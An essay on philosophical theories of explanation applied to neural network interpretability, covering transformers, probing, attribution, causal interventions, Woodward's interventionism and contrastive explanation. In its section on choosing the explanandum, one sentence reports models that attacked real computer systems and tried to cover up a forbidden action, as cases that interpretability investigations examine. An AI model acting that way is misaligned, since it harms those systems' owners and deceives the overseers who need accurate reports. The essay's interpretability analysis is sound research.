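# Interventionist, Contrastive and Mechanistic Explanation in Neural Network Interpretability

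## What an explanation of a neural network has to explain

Neural network interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute and why they produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numerical weights that determine the network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers therefore examine a network after training, and many of their papers conclude that the model did one thing because of another.

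Philosophers of science have worked for decades on what such a "because" requires. They call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and what explains it the *explanans*. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) uses the stock example of a window that shattered (the explanandum) because someone threw a rock at it (the explanans). Three accounts of how an explanans must relate to its explanandum matter for neural networks. On the interventionist account, an explanation identifies the factors whose manipulation would change the outcome, and how the outcome would change. On the contrastive account, an explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by citing a difference between what happened and the alternative. On the mechanistic account, an explanation shows how organised parts, through their activities, together produce the phenomenon.

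Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm goes off while someone is making toast. An interventionist would cite the smoke, because with less of it the alarm would have stayed silent, whereas using a different plate would have changed nothing. A contrastive explanation depends on the alternative being asked about. The kitchen alarm went off rather than the hall alarm because it is nearer the toaster, and it went off today rather than yesterday because yesterday the toast didn't burn. A mechanist would describe how the alarm works: smoke enters a chamber and scatters light onto a sensor, the sensor's current rises past a threshold, and a circuit sounds the horn. All these answers can be true together, and most people who own a smoke alarm know the first two kinds but not the mechanism.

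Interpretability researchers draw on these ideas. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe that people who try to reverse-engineer networks have adopted causal commitments from the philosophical literature without stating them, and that their causal interpretations often go beyond what their evidence supports.

### One prompt through a transformer

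Nearly all large language models are transformers, and a single prompt can illustrate their parts. Researchers use prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), to test whether a model has learned subject–verb agreement. The verb should be "are", since the subject is "keys". A model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would favour "is".

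A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, the units the model operates on. Common words usually make one token each, so this prompt has about five. Rarer words are split into several tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and combines it with information about the token's position. From then on, the model keeps a running vector at each position, called the *residual stream*.

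The stream passes through a stack of *layers*, and each layer adds to it twice. The first addition comes from several *attention heads* working in parallel. For every position, a head computes a weight for each position up to and including that one, then adds to the stream a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the stream at each position separately. If h₀ stands for the starting vectors, and aᵢ and mᵢ for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer i add, the stream after n layers is

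hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

The notation here simplifies that of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a rescaling step. The sum makes transformers well suited to this kind of study, because a researcher can ask what any one head or MLP contributed. But the terms are not independent, because each head computes its addition from the stream as it stands at that point. Removing a₁ therefore alters everything after it.

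The model predicts the next word from the last position, "cabinet". MLPs work on each position separately, so any information about "keys" in the stream there must have come through attention heads. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at that position into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 2, "are" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Many experiments use this logit difference as their measure.

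An *activation* is any value the network computes as it processes a prompt, such as the output of one head or the stream at "keys" after the tenth layer. Unlike the weights, activations change from prompt to prompt.

### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

Anyone who has the weights of a neural network can recompute every activation exactly, and a neuroscientist has nothing comparable for a brain. Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that an open network still needs explaining, because one could write a whole language model as a single composite function and it would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a given context. For the prompt about the keys, it would be an enormous list of multiplications and additions that ends in a higher number for "are" than for "is". If some step carries the plural from "keys"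 to the last position, the list would include that step but not distinguish it from the rest.

Räz reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Citing the entire history of an output, including the model, the training process and all the data, does not explain the output, because nobody could take it in. An explanation has to be both true to the facts and graspable. These requirements conflict, because people make an account graspable by omitting, averaging and idealising, and every idealisation loses some accuracy. The two arguments differ slightly on what is wrong with the complete description. Räz objects largely to its size, and accepts that when the model is a linear formula with a few variables, writing out the formula answers the question in full. Millière and Buckner want an explanation to show causal organisation, and on their view even a short summary would fail if it did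 not pick out the operations on which the outcome depends.

In 2024, Millière and Buckner also named a common mistake in arguments about language models, the *re-description fallacy*. Critics commit it when they argue that a system cannot have some capacity simply because its operations also fit a more deflationary description. For example, they might argue that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices. This argument needs a further premise, that nothing fitting the deflationary description could have the capacity. Without that premise, the same reasoning would prove that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings. Millière and Buckner have since identified two errors in the next-token version. It overlooks the later stages of training, which optimise a model for other things, and it treats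 the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

The fallacy concerns denials that a model has some capacity, but the opposite inference fails for the same reason. The fact that a model multiplies matrices does not rule out a grasp of grammar, and it is not evidence of one either. A network that tracks the subject of a sentence and a network that copies the grammatical number of the nearest noun both multiply matrices, so we need experiments on the trained network to tell them apart.

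### Choosing the explanandum

A request to "explain this model" is too vague to act on. Räz proposes that researchers state which part of machine learning they want to explain and which part they will use to explain it. A bank customer may want to know why a model refused a particular loan. Someone else may want to know how the function the model computes behaves in general, or may want an explanation that includes how training produced that function.

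For the agreement prompt, the narrowest thing to explain is a single output, why the model ranked "are" highest. A wider one is the general capacity to make verbs agree across thousands of sentences with a distracting noun in between. Research on circuits, the subsets of a network's components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, is divided in the same way. Barez and colleagues report that in work on capabilities, researchers define the capacity by a dataset of prompts and look for a small set of components that recovers the model's performance on it. In query-level work, they trace how internal features interact on a single prompt. One kind of result can't be read as the other, because components that suffice on average may have mattered little in a particular sentence, and a trace of one sentence may include a feature of the word "cabinet" that has no role elsewhere.

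Comparing two models changes the question again. If one model outputs "are" and another outputs "is", the explanation has to cite a difference between them. A part they share can't explain why their outputs differ, even if both models need it. Räz warns that a badly chosen contrast can hide what most needs explaining. When people ask only how an applicant would have to change to get a different decision, they take the decision-making model as given, and the better question may be why anyone used that model rather than another.

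One may instead want to know how training produced the behaviour. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained models only on text in which subject and verb are next to each other. The models still got agreement right in new sentences with many words in between, so they cannot have memorised long-distance examples. This is evidence about where the capacity comes from, but it does not show which attention heads produce the agreement. Methods that trace a behaviour to particular training examples have the same limitation, since most of them bypass the network's internal computation.

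In practice, the explanandum can be messier than any of these. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need at the AI company Anthropic to investigate why a model misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up a forbidden action. These investigations often need to establish what the model was "thinking" or which features of the situation drove its decision. The explanandum is then an episode that spans a great many tokens, whereas most current methods for finding circuits, according to Barez and colleagues, explain how a model produces a single token.

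### Probing, attribution and intervention

Researchers look inside networks in three main ways, and the results support claims of very different strength. In *probing*, they train a separate small classifier to predict a property from a network's activations. To look for grammatical number, they would collect activations at the last position of many prompts, label each prompt by whether its subject is singular or plural, and test the classifier on new prompts. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

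*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports this gap in BAGEL, a model that handles both images and text. Probes recovered the property under study with at least 99.9% accuracy at every layer, but interventions at the layers that looked most important did not produce the selective effect the experimenters were looking for. In another model, Chameleon-7B, probes scored 100% at every layer although the layers differed in their causal role, so the probe scores could not be used to decide where to intervene.

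*Attribution* methods score each part of the input for its influence on the output, for example by calculating how sensitive the output is to small changes in that part. A high score for "keys" and a low one for "cabinet" would suggest that the right noun matters, but not what happens to it between input and output. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some have proved insensitive to the model's parameters, even though an explanation of a model should depend on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also cites impossibility results showing that, across broad classes of models, no attribution method can meet all the conditions that people intuitively want it to meet.

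In a *causal intervention*, the researcher changes something inside the network and lets the rest of the computation run. The change may be an ablation, which removes a component's contribution, or activation patching, which swaps in an activation from another run. Other interventions, such as iterative nullspace projection, remove information instead of a component. The researcher trains a probe to detect a property such as grammatical number, removes the probe's direction from the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until the linear information about number is gone. If the model then makes more agreement errors, it was probably using that information. Millière and Buckner report that Lasri and colleagues (2022) found this kind of impairment when they erased number from a model's activations.

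Results from probes and interventions are easy to overstate. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. If a probe on some layer predicts refusals, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, we can conclude that the change has this effect under the conditions tested. We cannot conclude that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak.

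### A network as a causal model

A *causal model* consists of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, a rule that determines its value from theirs. In the kitchen, the amount of smoke depends on whether the toast burns and whether the window is open, and the alarm depends on the smoke. To intervene on a variable is to set its value directly instead of using its rule, while leaving the other rules unchanged. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, such as "if the window had been open, the alarm would have stayed silent." To evaluate this with the model, one starts from the circumstances of that morning, sets the window to open, and uses the rules to work out the smoke and then the alarm.

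A neural network fits this form almost directly. Joshi and colleagues write it as a chain in which a⁽⁰⁾ is the input, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) gives each layer's activations from those of the layer before, and the last term is the output. The activations are the variables and the layer functions are the rules. Researchers can also use a separate variable for each head or neuron. Unlike a doctor with a patient, they know every rule exactly and can run the same case again with one thing changed. For example, they can run the model once more to see whether it would still have scored "are" above "is" on this prompt if a certain head had contributed nothing.

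Joshi and colleagues are nonetheless wary of counterfactual claims, which they regard as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their caution seems to matter most when the counterfactual is stated in human terms. "Had the model treated the subject as singular" does not name any variable in the network, so somebody has to propose which pattern of activations amounts to treating a subject as singular, and two reasonable proposals may give different answers. The weights define a causal model with an enormous number of variables and no such labels. A researcher who wants an explanation therefore has to build a smaller model, with variables that people can name, and then intervene on the network to test whether it behaves as the smaller model predicts.

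## Explanation as knowing what would change

If a certain attention head carries the plural from "keys" to the end of the prompt, then removing the head should make "is" more likely. On the interventionist account, to have an explanation is to be able to draw such conclusions. The philosopher James Woodward set out the account at length in 2003. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, calls it the most popular account of scientific explanation outside explainable AI (XAI).

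### What counts as an intervention

Interventionists start by defining causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E, or the probabilities of E's values. C and E are variables, which can be anything that takes at least two values. According to Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), X causes Y in given circumstances if some intervention that moves X from one value to another changes Y, even if this holds for only one pair of values. For example, if a dial rings a bell at 10 but does nothing from 0 to 9, its position is still a cause of the ringing. The intervention doesn't have to be one that anyone could carry out.

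The definition therefore depends on what an intervention is. Woodward gives four conditions for a variable I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y. In the smoke alarm example, X is the smoke in the alarm's chamber, Y is the horn, and I is a pump that feeds smoke into the chamber.

1. I causes X. The pump has to alter the amount of smoke in the chamber.
2. I acts as a switch for the other causes of X, so that at some settings of I, X depends on I alone. With a sealed hood over the alarm, burning toast no longer affects the smoke inside.
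3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. A pump that shook the alarm until the horn went off would fail this condition.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a path avoiding X. An experimenter who ran the pump only while somebody was pressing the test button would learn nothing about smoke.

A randomised experiment is the standard real example of an intervention. An intervention on a variable must affect the outcome only through that variable, and failures of this condition are easy to overlook. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, imagine someone watering a plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it. This is not an intervention on water, because the hose also affects the plant's height through the damage. Similarly, overwriting an activation inside a network may disturb more than the thing under study.

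### From a cause to an explanation

An explanation in Woodward's sense combines a generalisation G, Y = g(X), which relates changes in X to changes in Y, with a statement that X has its actual value x. Together these form the explanans, and the explanandum is that Y = y. To be minimally explanatory, the explanation must meet three conditions. The explanans and explanandum must both be at least approximately true. G must give the actual value y when X = x. And there must be an intervention that changes X to another value, x′, for which G correctly gives a different value of Y, y′.

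The third condition separates this account from Carl Hempel's older view that explaining an outcome means deducing it from laws and circumstances. Suppose Jones, a man, takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. One can deduce this from the exceptionless truth that men who take the pills don't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain it, because Jones would not have become pregnant without them either. The condition also gives explanations a direction. One can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, because changing the shadow wouldn't change the pole. Buijsman points out that the direction reverses for an algorithm that calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows. The shadow's length does explain the algorithm's output, because the output depends on it, so what explains a prediction may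 not explain the thing predicted.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this works. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take one with two inputs, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 2h.

For the input (3, 1), h is 2 and y is 4. One explanation of why y is 4 cites the rule y = 2(x₁ − x₂) and the values x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. If we set x₁ to 5, the rule and the network both give 8, so the explanation meets Woodward's conditions. If we set x₁ to 0, the rule gives −2, but the network gives 0. A generalisation's *invariance* is the range of interventions over which it holds. With x₂ held at 1, this rule is invariant for x₁ ≥ 1 and fails below that.

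The generalisation can explain the output of 4 even though it fails at 0. On the interventionist account, an explanatory generalisation need not be a law of nature or hold without exception. Hooke's law, F = −kX, explains the pull of a spring even though it stops holding when the spring is stretched too far.

We can also intervene on the hidden unit. If we overwrite h with 5, y becomes 10 whatever the inputs are, as the second condition on interventions requires. The rule y = 2h holds even at h = −1, a value the network could never reach by itself. So "y was 4 because h was 2" is also an explanation, though we can use it to answer what-if questions only about h, not about the inputs.

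### What makes one explanation deeper than another

One correct answer to a what-if question is enough for a minimal explanation. Beyond that, explanations differ in depth, which Hitchcock and Woodward tie to invariance. They list seven ways in which one generalisation can be more invariant than another. For example, it may be more accurate within the same range, or hold over a wider range, as y = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) does compared with the first rule. Its range may surround the actual values instead of lying to one side of them. It may also depend less on how someone sets a value. A plant won't grow tall if it gets a whole season's water on the last day, so a rule with a separate variable for each week's water is more invariant than one that uses the total.

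Another item on the list matters a good deal for anyone who tests a network at only a few points. Hold x₂ at 1 and consider the rule

y = 2(x₁ − 1) + (x₁ − 3)(x₁ − 5).

This rule gives 4 at x₁ = 3 and 8 at x₁ = 5, as the network does, so it passes the same test as the first rule. But at x₁ = 4 it gives 5, while the network gives 6. Hitchcock and Woodward, who use a similarly doctored version of Galileo's law of free fall, deny that such a rule explains anything. They suggest requiring a generalisation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, which excludes rules that are correct only at scattered points.

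The two remaining ways, which they treat as essentially one, turn a background condition into a variable. In their view, this makes the resulting depth perhaps the most fundamental kind. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall near the Earth's surface to its duration. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also cover what would happen if the Earth were heavier. In the small network, the output weight of 2 is a background condition. Replacing it with a variable, as in y = w·max(0, x₁ − x₂), leaves every prediction about the inputs unchanged, but also shows that the answer would have been 6 if training had ended with w = 3.

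Accuracy and explanatory power can conflict. A simple equation fitted to measurements of plant height may be more accurate for those plants than a physiological theory of growth that explains far more.

None of the seven is a matter of applying to more *things*. Hitchcock and Woodward call that kind of generality scope, and they argue that scope alone adds no depth. If we join Galileo's law to the Boyle–Charles law of gases, the result covers both falling bodies and gases. But it explains why a stone took three seconds to fall no better than Galileo's law does alone, because it adds no information about what the time of fall depends on. They also compare two neural circuits, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. If the rules for both circuits are invariant under the same interventions, they explain equally well. It would follow that finding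 the same kind of attention head in twenty language models doesn't deepen the explanation of the first model, though it may save researchers work or make them more confident that they described the head correctly.

### Buijsman's version for AI

Buijsman adapts the definition to an opaque model b. Explaining b's output on an input X₁ requires a generalisation G that matches b, to within a chosen error ε, on both X₁ and at least one other input X₂ for which b gives a different output.

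Several popular tools fail this test. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a classification, but gives no rule for how they affect it. LORE, a tool that produces rules for single decisions, comes closer. In Buijsman's example, one rule says that a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car is refused a loan, and another says that an income above 900 would get the loan. Neither rule covers incomes between 800 and 900, and no single rule covers both outcomes. Buijsman thinks such tools can still be useful. If a saliency map highlights the sky when the task is to spot a tank, it shows that something has gone wrong, whether or not it counts as an explanation.

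Buijsman also argues that a single counterfactual explains little. "Had the Earth been heavier, the ball would not have broken the window" may be true, but it is baffling until someone adds that the ball would have dropped to the ground first. Some experimental evidence supports this. In a study by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), people shown two counterfactual cases for each of a system's decisions did no better than people given no explanation, either at naming the relevant factor or at predicting what the system would do. People given a rule were better at naming the factor but not at predicting. The experimenters suspected that their rules, which each covered a single decision, were too narrow.

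Buijsman's recommendations on depth concern abstraction, accuracy and breadth. Abstract variables are better because they cover more counterfactual cases. One image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but got the same picture right when the shovel was red or blue. "The image is mostly yellow" is a better explanation than a list of yellow pixels, since the mistake presumably does not depend on those exact pixels. But a variable can be too abstract. If a pigeon pecks at a red target, "something stimulated it" is more abstract than "the target was red", but it also covers food and tickling, which made no difference on this occasion. Buijsman therefore follows the philosopher Thomas Blanchard in putting specificity first and prefers the more abstract variable only when no specificity is lost. One can measure accuracy by G's average squared error against the model.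 Accuracy trades off against abstraction and breadth, so a small decision tree may explain more than a larger and slightly more accurate one.

Buijsman disagrees with Hitchcock and Woodward about breadth. One classifier used fingers to recognise the tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for photographs, because fingers and tench appeared together in the training data and using the fingers was the easiest way to be accurate. Buijsman considers this explanation better because it also fits a hiring system that rejects women for engineering jobs. On this view, the model itself is one of the variables in G, and a G that covers more models is better.

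That looks like the scope that Hitchcock and Woodward dismissed, but the tench example doesn't need it. The explanation is good because it identifies the training data as something this classifier's behaviour depends on, and implies that training on photographs of tench without hands would have changed the result. Buijsman makes nearly the same point when he argues that other models are relevant because a classifier retrained on different data is, strictly speaking, a different model. But a retrained tench classifier shows what the original would have done if trained differently, and a hiring system doesn't. Buijsman grants that the models covered ought to be relevant to the one in question, but leaves open what relevance means. It could mean that a model counts only if the original could have been that model, had its data or training differed. This would bring the proposal back into line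 with Hitchcock and Woodward.

### Would the full list of weights explain best?

Buijsman wants breadth partly to solve a puzzle. If G is the function the model computes, it is perfectly accurate and covers every input, so why isn't it the best possible explanation? Buijsman answers that G's variables are too fine-grained and that G applies to only one model. If breadth across models adds no depth, only the first reason remains, and it assumes that more abstract explanations are better. Two philosophers have argued that interventionists have no grounds for preferring abstract explanations.

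Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, considers a gas kept at constant temperature while someone pulls out the piston of its cylinder. One could explain the new pressure by following every molecule through its collisions, or by citing the ideal gas law. Woodward (2003) claimed that the gas law gives information that the molecular explanation lacks. Weslake replies that physicists get the general result by working through the molecular explanation for a range of starting conditions, so it already contains that information. He argues that fundamental physics answers every what-if question that any other science can answer. If answering more of these questions makes an explanation deeper, fundamental physics always explains best. Weslake thinks this conclusion is wrong and counts it against the account. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*,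 adds that the lower level answers extra questions. A description of a car's engine covers everything that the link between pedal and acceleration covers, and also what would happen if that link broke.

The objection is even harder to meet for a neural network. Nobody can follow the molecules in a gas, but anyone with a network's weights can change one thing and rerun it, so the weights are enough to answer every question about what would happen if something changed.

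Woodward has two replies. The first is that an explanation must exhibit the pattern of dependence. The behaviour of the stock market may follow in principle from particle physics, but saying so does not explain a crash. This reply works better for the physics cases than for networks, because anyone can print out a network's whole calculation, and Woodward allows that a derivation may count as exhibited even if no human can follow it. One could still object that each run of the network answers one question and leaves the pattern unstated. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the case against counting the weights as an explanation depend on how much one can read off them.

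The second reply is stronger. Woodward calls fine-grained variables *conditionally irrelevant* to an outcome if they affect it on their own but make no further difference once the values of certain coarser variables are fixed. In the small network, let d = x₁ − x₂. The inputs (3, 1), (5, 3) and (100, 98) all have d = 2, and all give y = 4. Both x₁ and x₂ affect y, but once d is fixed, changing them makes no further difference. An explanation of y in terms of d therefore leaves out nothing that y depends on. Woodward concludes only that the coarse explanation is *no worse* than the fine one, and sees no need to show that it is better.

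For this to work, every fine-grained variation compatible with the coarse value must leave the outcome unchanged, though in practice nearly every one is enough. Gases come very close to this, since almost all arrangements of molecules with the same temperature, pressure and volume behave alike. Where no such coarse variables exist, we have what the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff called "model chaos", in which modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks. Woodward accepts that a coarse explanation would then be inadequate.

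Whether the weights best explain a network's behaviour depends on the network and the behaviour, and researchers can test it. For the prompt about the keys, the natural coarse variable is the grammatical number of the subject. If this is the right variable, swapping in activations from other sentences with plural subjects should rarely or never make "is" more likely than "are". If some swaps do, the variable leaves out something that affects the output.

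The answer also depends on which changes one asks about. Suppose further training raises the weight on x₁ from 1 to 1.5. The input (3, 1) now gives 7 and (5, 3) gives 9, although d is 2 for both. A coarse explanation that is complete for the current model may fail after fine-tuning.

Franklin-Hall also objects that interventionists let almost anything be a variable. Woodward prefers causes that are proportional to their effects, meaning just specific enough to bring them about. If a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet target, the target's being red is supposed to explain the pecking better than its being scarlet. But if the alternative to scarlet is cyan, then scarlet and cyan correspond to pecking and not pecking just as neatly as red and non-red do. To avoid this, we could require the variable to cover every way in which pecking might come about, but then the best explanation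 would be "red, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or electrical stimulation of the brain", which no scientist would offer. Woodward grants that the earlier formulation of proportionality was inadequate. He now says red is preferable because it captures more of the conditions under which the pigeon pecks. He treats the parts of the long disjunction as separate variables, because a pigeon can be exposed to any combination of them. Keeping them separate also lets us say that a blindfold would stop the pigeon responding to red but not to tickling.

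This seems right about the pigeon, but Woodward offers no general rule for when to merge or separate variables. Common sense is enough for pigeons. Inside a network, the researcher has to invent the variables, and under an account this permissive, very contrived algorithms may qualify as explanations. "No worse" is also a weaker claim than Millière and Buckner's, which was that the complete description of a network is useless as an explanation. Their claim needs something like Räz's requirement that people be able to grasp an explanation, which isn't part of the interventionist definition.

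### Does a mathematical function have causes?

Another objection is that none of this is causal. A trained network is a function, and its output for a given input is as much a matter of arithmetic as 2 + 2 = 4. Buijsman himself came to this view, arguing in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that machine learning systems are abstract objects because people define and analyse them mathematically, and because they are software, which is not identical with any particular machine that runs it. Electrical events on a chip do cause one another, but someone who asks why a model refused a loan is not asking about those events.

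Interventionists had already left room for dependence that isn't causal. Hitchcock and Woodward note that planetary orbits are stable in three-dimensional space but would not be in a space with more dimensions, yet it makes little sense to speak of intervening on the number of dimensions. They suggest that a theory gives a non-causal explanation when it answers a what-if question that isn't about an intervention. The bridges of Königsberg are a closer parallel to networks. People can build or demolish bridges, but a theorem determines whether a given layout lets someone cross each bridge exactly once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about computational explanations. Some consider them causal as long as they correctly describe how outputs vary under interventions on inputs, while others class them with the mathematical cases.

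Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four conditions and finds that a change to a model's input, or to some internal part of the model, can still meet them. Without that word, however, the conditions no longer establish that the input explains the output rather than the reverse. Equations can be read both ways, and some tools start from a desired output and calculate the nearest input that would produce it. Buijsman bases the direction of explanation on the software's order of execution. Any machine that runs the model has to process the input before it reaches the output, and changing the output by hand leaves the input as it was.

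This answer takes the direction of explanation from causation in physical machines, so it is unclear how much the objection achieves. Interventions on internal activations raise a further problem for the objection. In the small network, h must mathematically equal 2 when the input is (3, 1), so "h is 5 and the input is (3, 1)" describes an impossibility. Some philosophers reason about impossible worlds, and Buijsman draws on their work. But nothing impossible happens on a computer when a program overwrites one number in memory and runs the remaining steps as usual. Researchers change activations in this way, which is a physical intervention with physical effects that the mathematics describes. The causal reading of their experiments seems at least as good as the mathematical one, and they would run the same experiments on either reading.

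Some facts about models do have purely mathematical explanations. Suppose a medical test estimates people's risk of carrying a disease, and more women than men carry it. Buijsman cites a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), which shows that, except in special cases, no such test can satisfy three common definitions of fairness between the two groups at once. If someone asks why a particular model violates one of these definitions, the theorem is a good answer, and intervening on the model's activations would not give a better one.

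## Explanation as saying why this rather than that

An explanation meets Woodward's conditions if it covers one intervention that would have changed the outcome, whatever the outcome would have changed to. Suppose that removing a certain attention head makes the model continue the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" with a comma instead of "are". The head made a difference, but this doesn't explain why the model chose "are" rather than "is". On the contrastive account, an explanation has to address a particular alternative. In "why P rather than Q?", P is the *fact* and Q, the alternative that did not happen, is the *foil*.

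The account began with observations about language in 1972, when the philosopher Fred Dretske drew attention to statements that carry an unspoken contrast, often marked by stress. "Ann burned the *toast*" contrasts the toast with, say, the bacon, while "*Ann* burned the toast" contrasts Ann with the other cooks. Bas van Fraassen (1980) and Alan Garfinkel (1981) applied the idea to explanation. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) discusses van Fraassen's best-known example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The question could be why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he chose it over the other fruits, or why Adam ate it rather than Satan. "Because he was hungry" may answer the first question but not the second. Van Fraassen concluded that we always explain a fact against a *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that did not come true. Garfinkel's example was the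 bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he was a robber at all.

### Lipton's difference condition

A foil narrows the question, but we still need a rule for what counts as an answer. Peter Lipton proposed the *difference condition*, under which an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the causal history of not-Q.

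Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the standard example of Smith and Jones. Smith contracted paresis, which only people with untreated syphilis get, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, it explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis, because it caused his paresis and Jones had no corresponding infection. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it does not explain why he contracted it and Jones did not.

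Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looks for a cause present only in the first. The condition accounts for why explanations change with the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why the famine struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought. India's lack of food reserves may explain the second contrast.

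David Lewis had suggested a different rule for explaining why P rather than Q, which was to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lewis once visited Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and an invitation from Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, although it would no longer explain his choice. The test also fails if both Smith and Jones had syphilis. Smith's syphilis passes because it could never have caused paresis in Jones, but it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis.

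Lipton admitted that his condition was too simple. The condition doesn't define a "corresponding" event. Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis is also an absence, but it has nothing to do with why he chose Monash over Oxford. The condition also works best when there are two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer for which the temperature didn't rise. Real cases also usually differ in many ways, and some of those differences may work against each other.

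### Foils that exclude the fact and foils that do not

A foil is *compatible* with the fact if both could have been true, as with Smith and Jones both contracting paresis, and *incompatible* if they could not, as with Christie and Johnson both winning a race that can have only one winner. In a language model, only one token can have the highest score after "The keys to the cabinet", so "is" is an incompatible foil to "are". We can also ask why the model ranked "are" first after "The keys to the cabinet" but not after "The key to the cabinet". This foil is compatible, because the model could have ranked "are" first after both prompts. To explain this contrast, we have to cite a difference between the two runs. The second prompt therefore helps to determine the answer, which is why the choice of corrupted prompt matters in activation patching.

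Gijsbers argues that "rather than" can introduce two different sorts of question. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, we want to know why Smith got it instead of staying free of it, and why Jones stayed free of it instead of getting it. This is a *contrast of parallels*, and we answer it by applying the same generalisation about syphilis twice. To explain why Kate rather than Frank won an essay prize, we need to apply "whoever writes the best essay wins" only once.

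Lipton connects the two kinds more closely. In his view, when we ask about Smith and Jones, we usually want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had not fallen ill. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with a Smith who stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that, so we use Jones as a stand-in. Researchers who study networks don't need a stand-in because they can rerun the prompt itself.

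### Is every explanation contrastive?

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel thought that every explanation involves a contrast, even if nobody mentions one. Khalifa, another supporter, notes that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than biology. Opponents argue that contrastive questions reduce to ordinary ones. Dennis Temple and John Carroll proposed that "why P rather than Q?" amounts to "why P and not Q?", which we answer by explaining P and explaining not-Q.

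Lipton replied with an example in which he went to see *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. But it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out. If so, one can explain the contrast without explaining the fact, and the reduction fails. Carroll answered that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this strange, because a preference only ranks the options. Someone who hates contemporary plays and hates older ones even more has the same preference, and it would be bizarre to give that preference as their reason for going to the theatre.

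Gijsbers argues that naming the foil lets the person answering assume that Lipton saw one of the two plays. Given that assumption, explaining why he saw *Jumpers* already explains why he didn't see *Candide*, so there is only one explanation to give. I think this is the decisive point against the reduction, and a logical point supports it. Shan observes in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* that when P and Q exclude each other, "P and not Q" is logically equivalent to P. The reduction would then give the same answer for every incompatible foil. But a race's high altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie without explaining why Johnson beat Williams, if Williams also runs well at altitude.

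Christopher Hitchcock's version of the reduction avoids these problems by treating an explanation of why P rather than Q as an explanation of P *given that either P or Q*. Shan considers this the most promising version but doubts that an explanation that presupposes "P or Q" is still non-contrastive.
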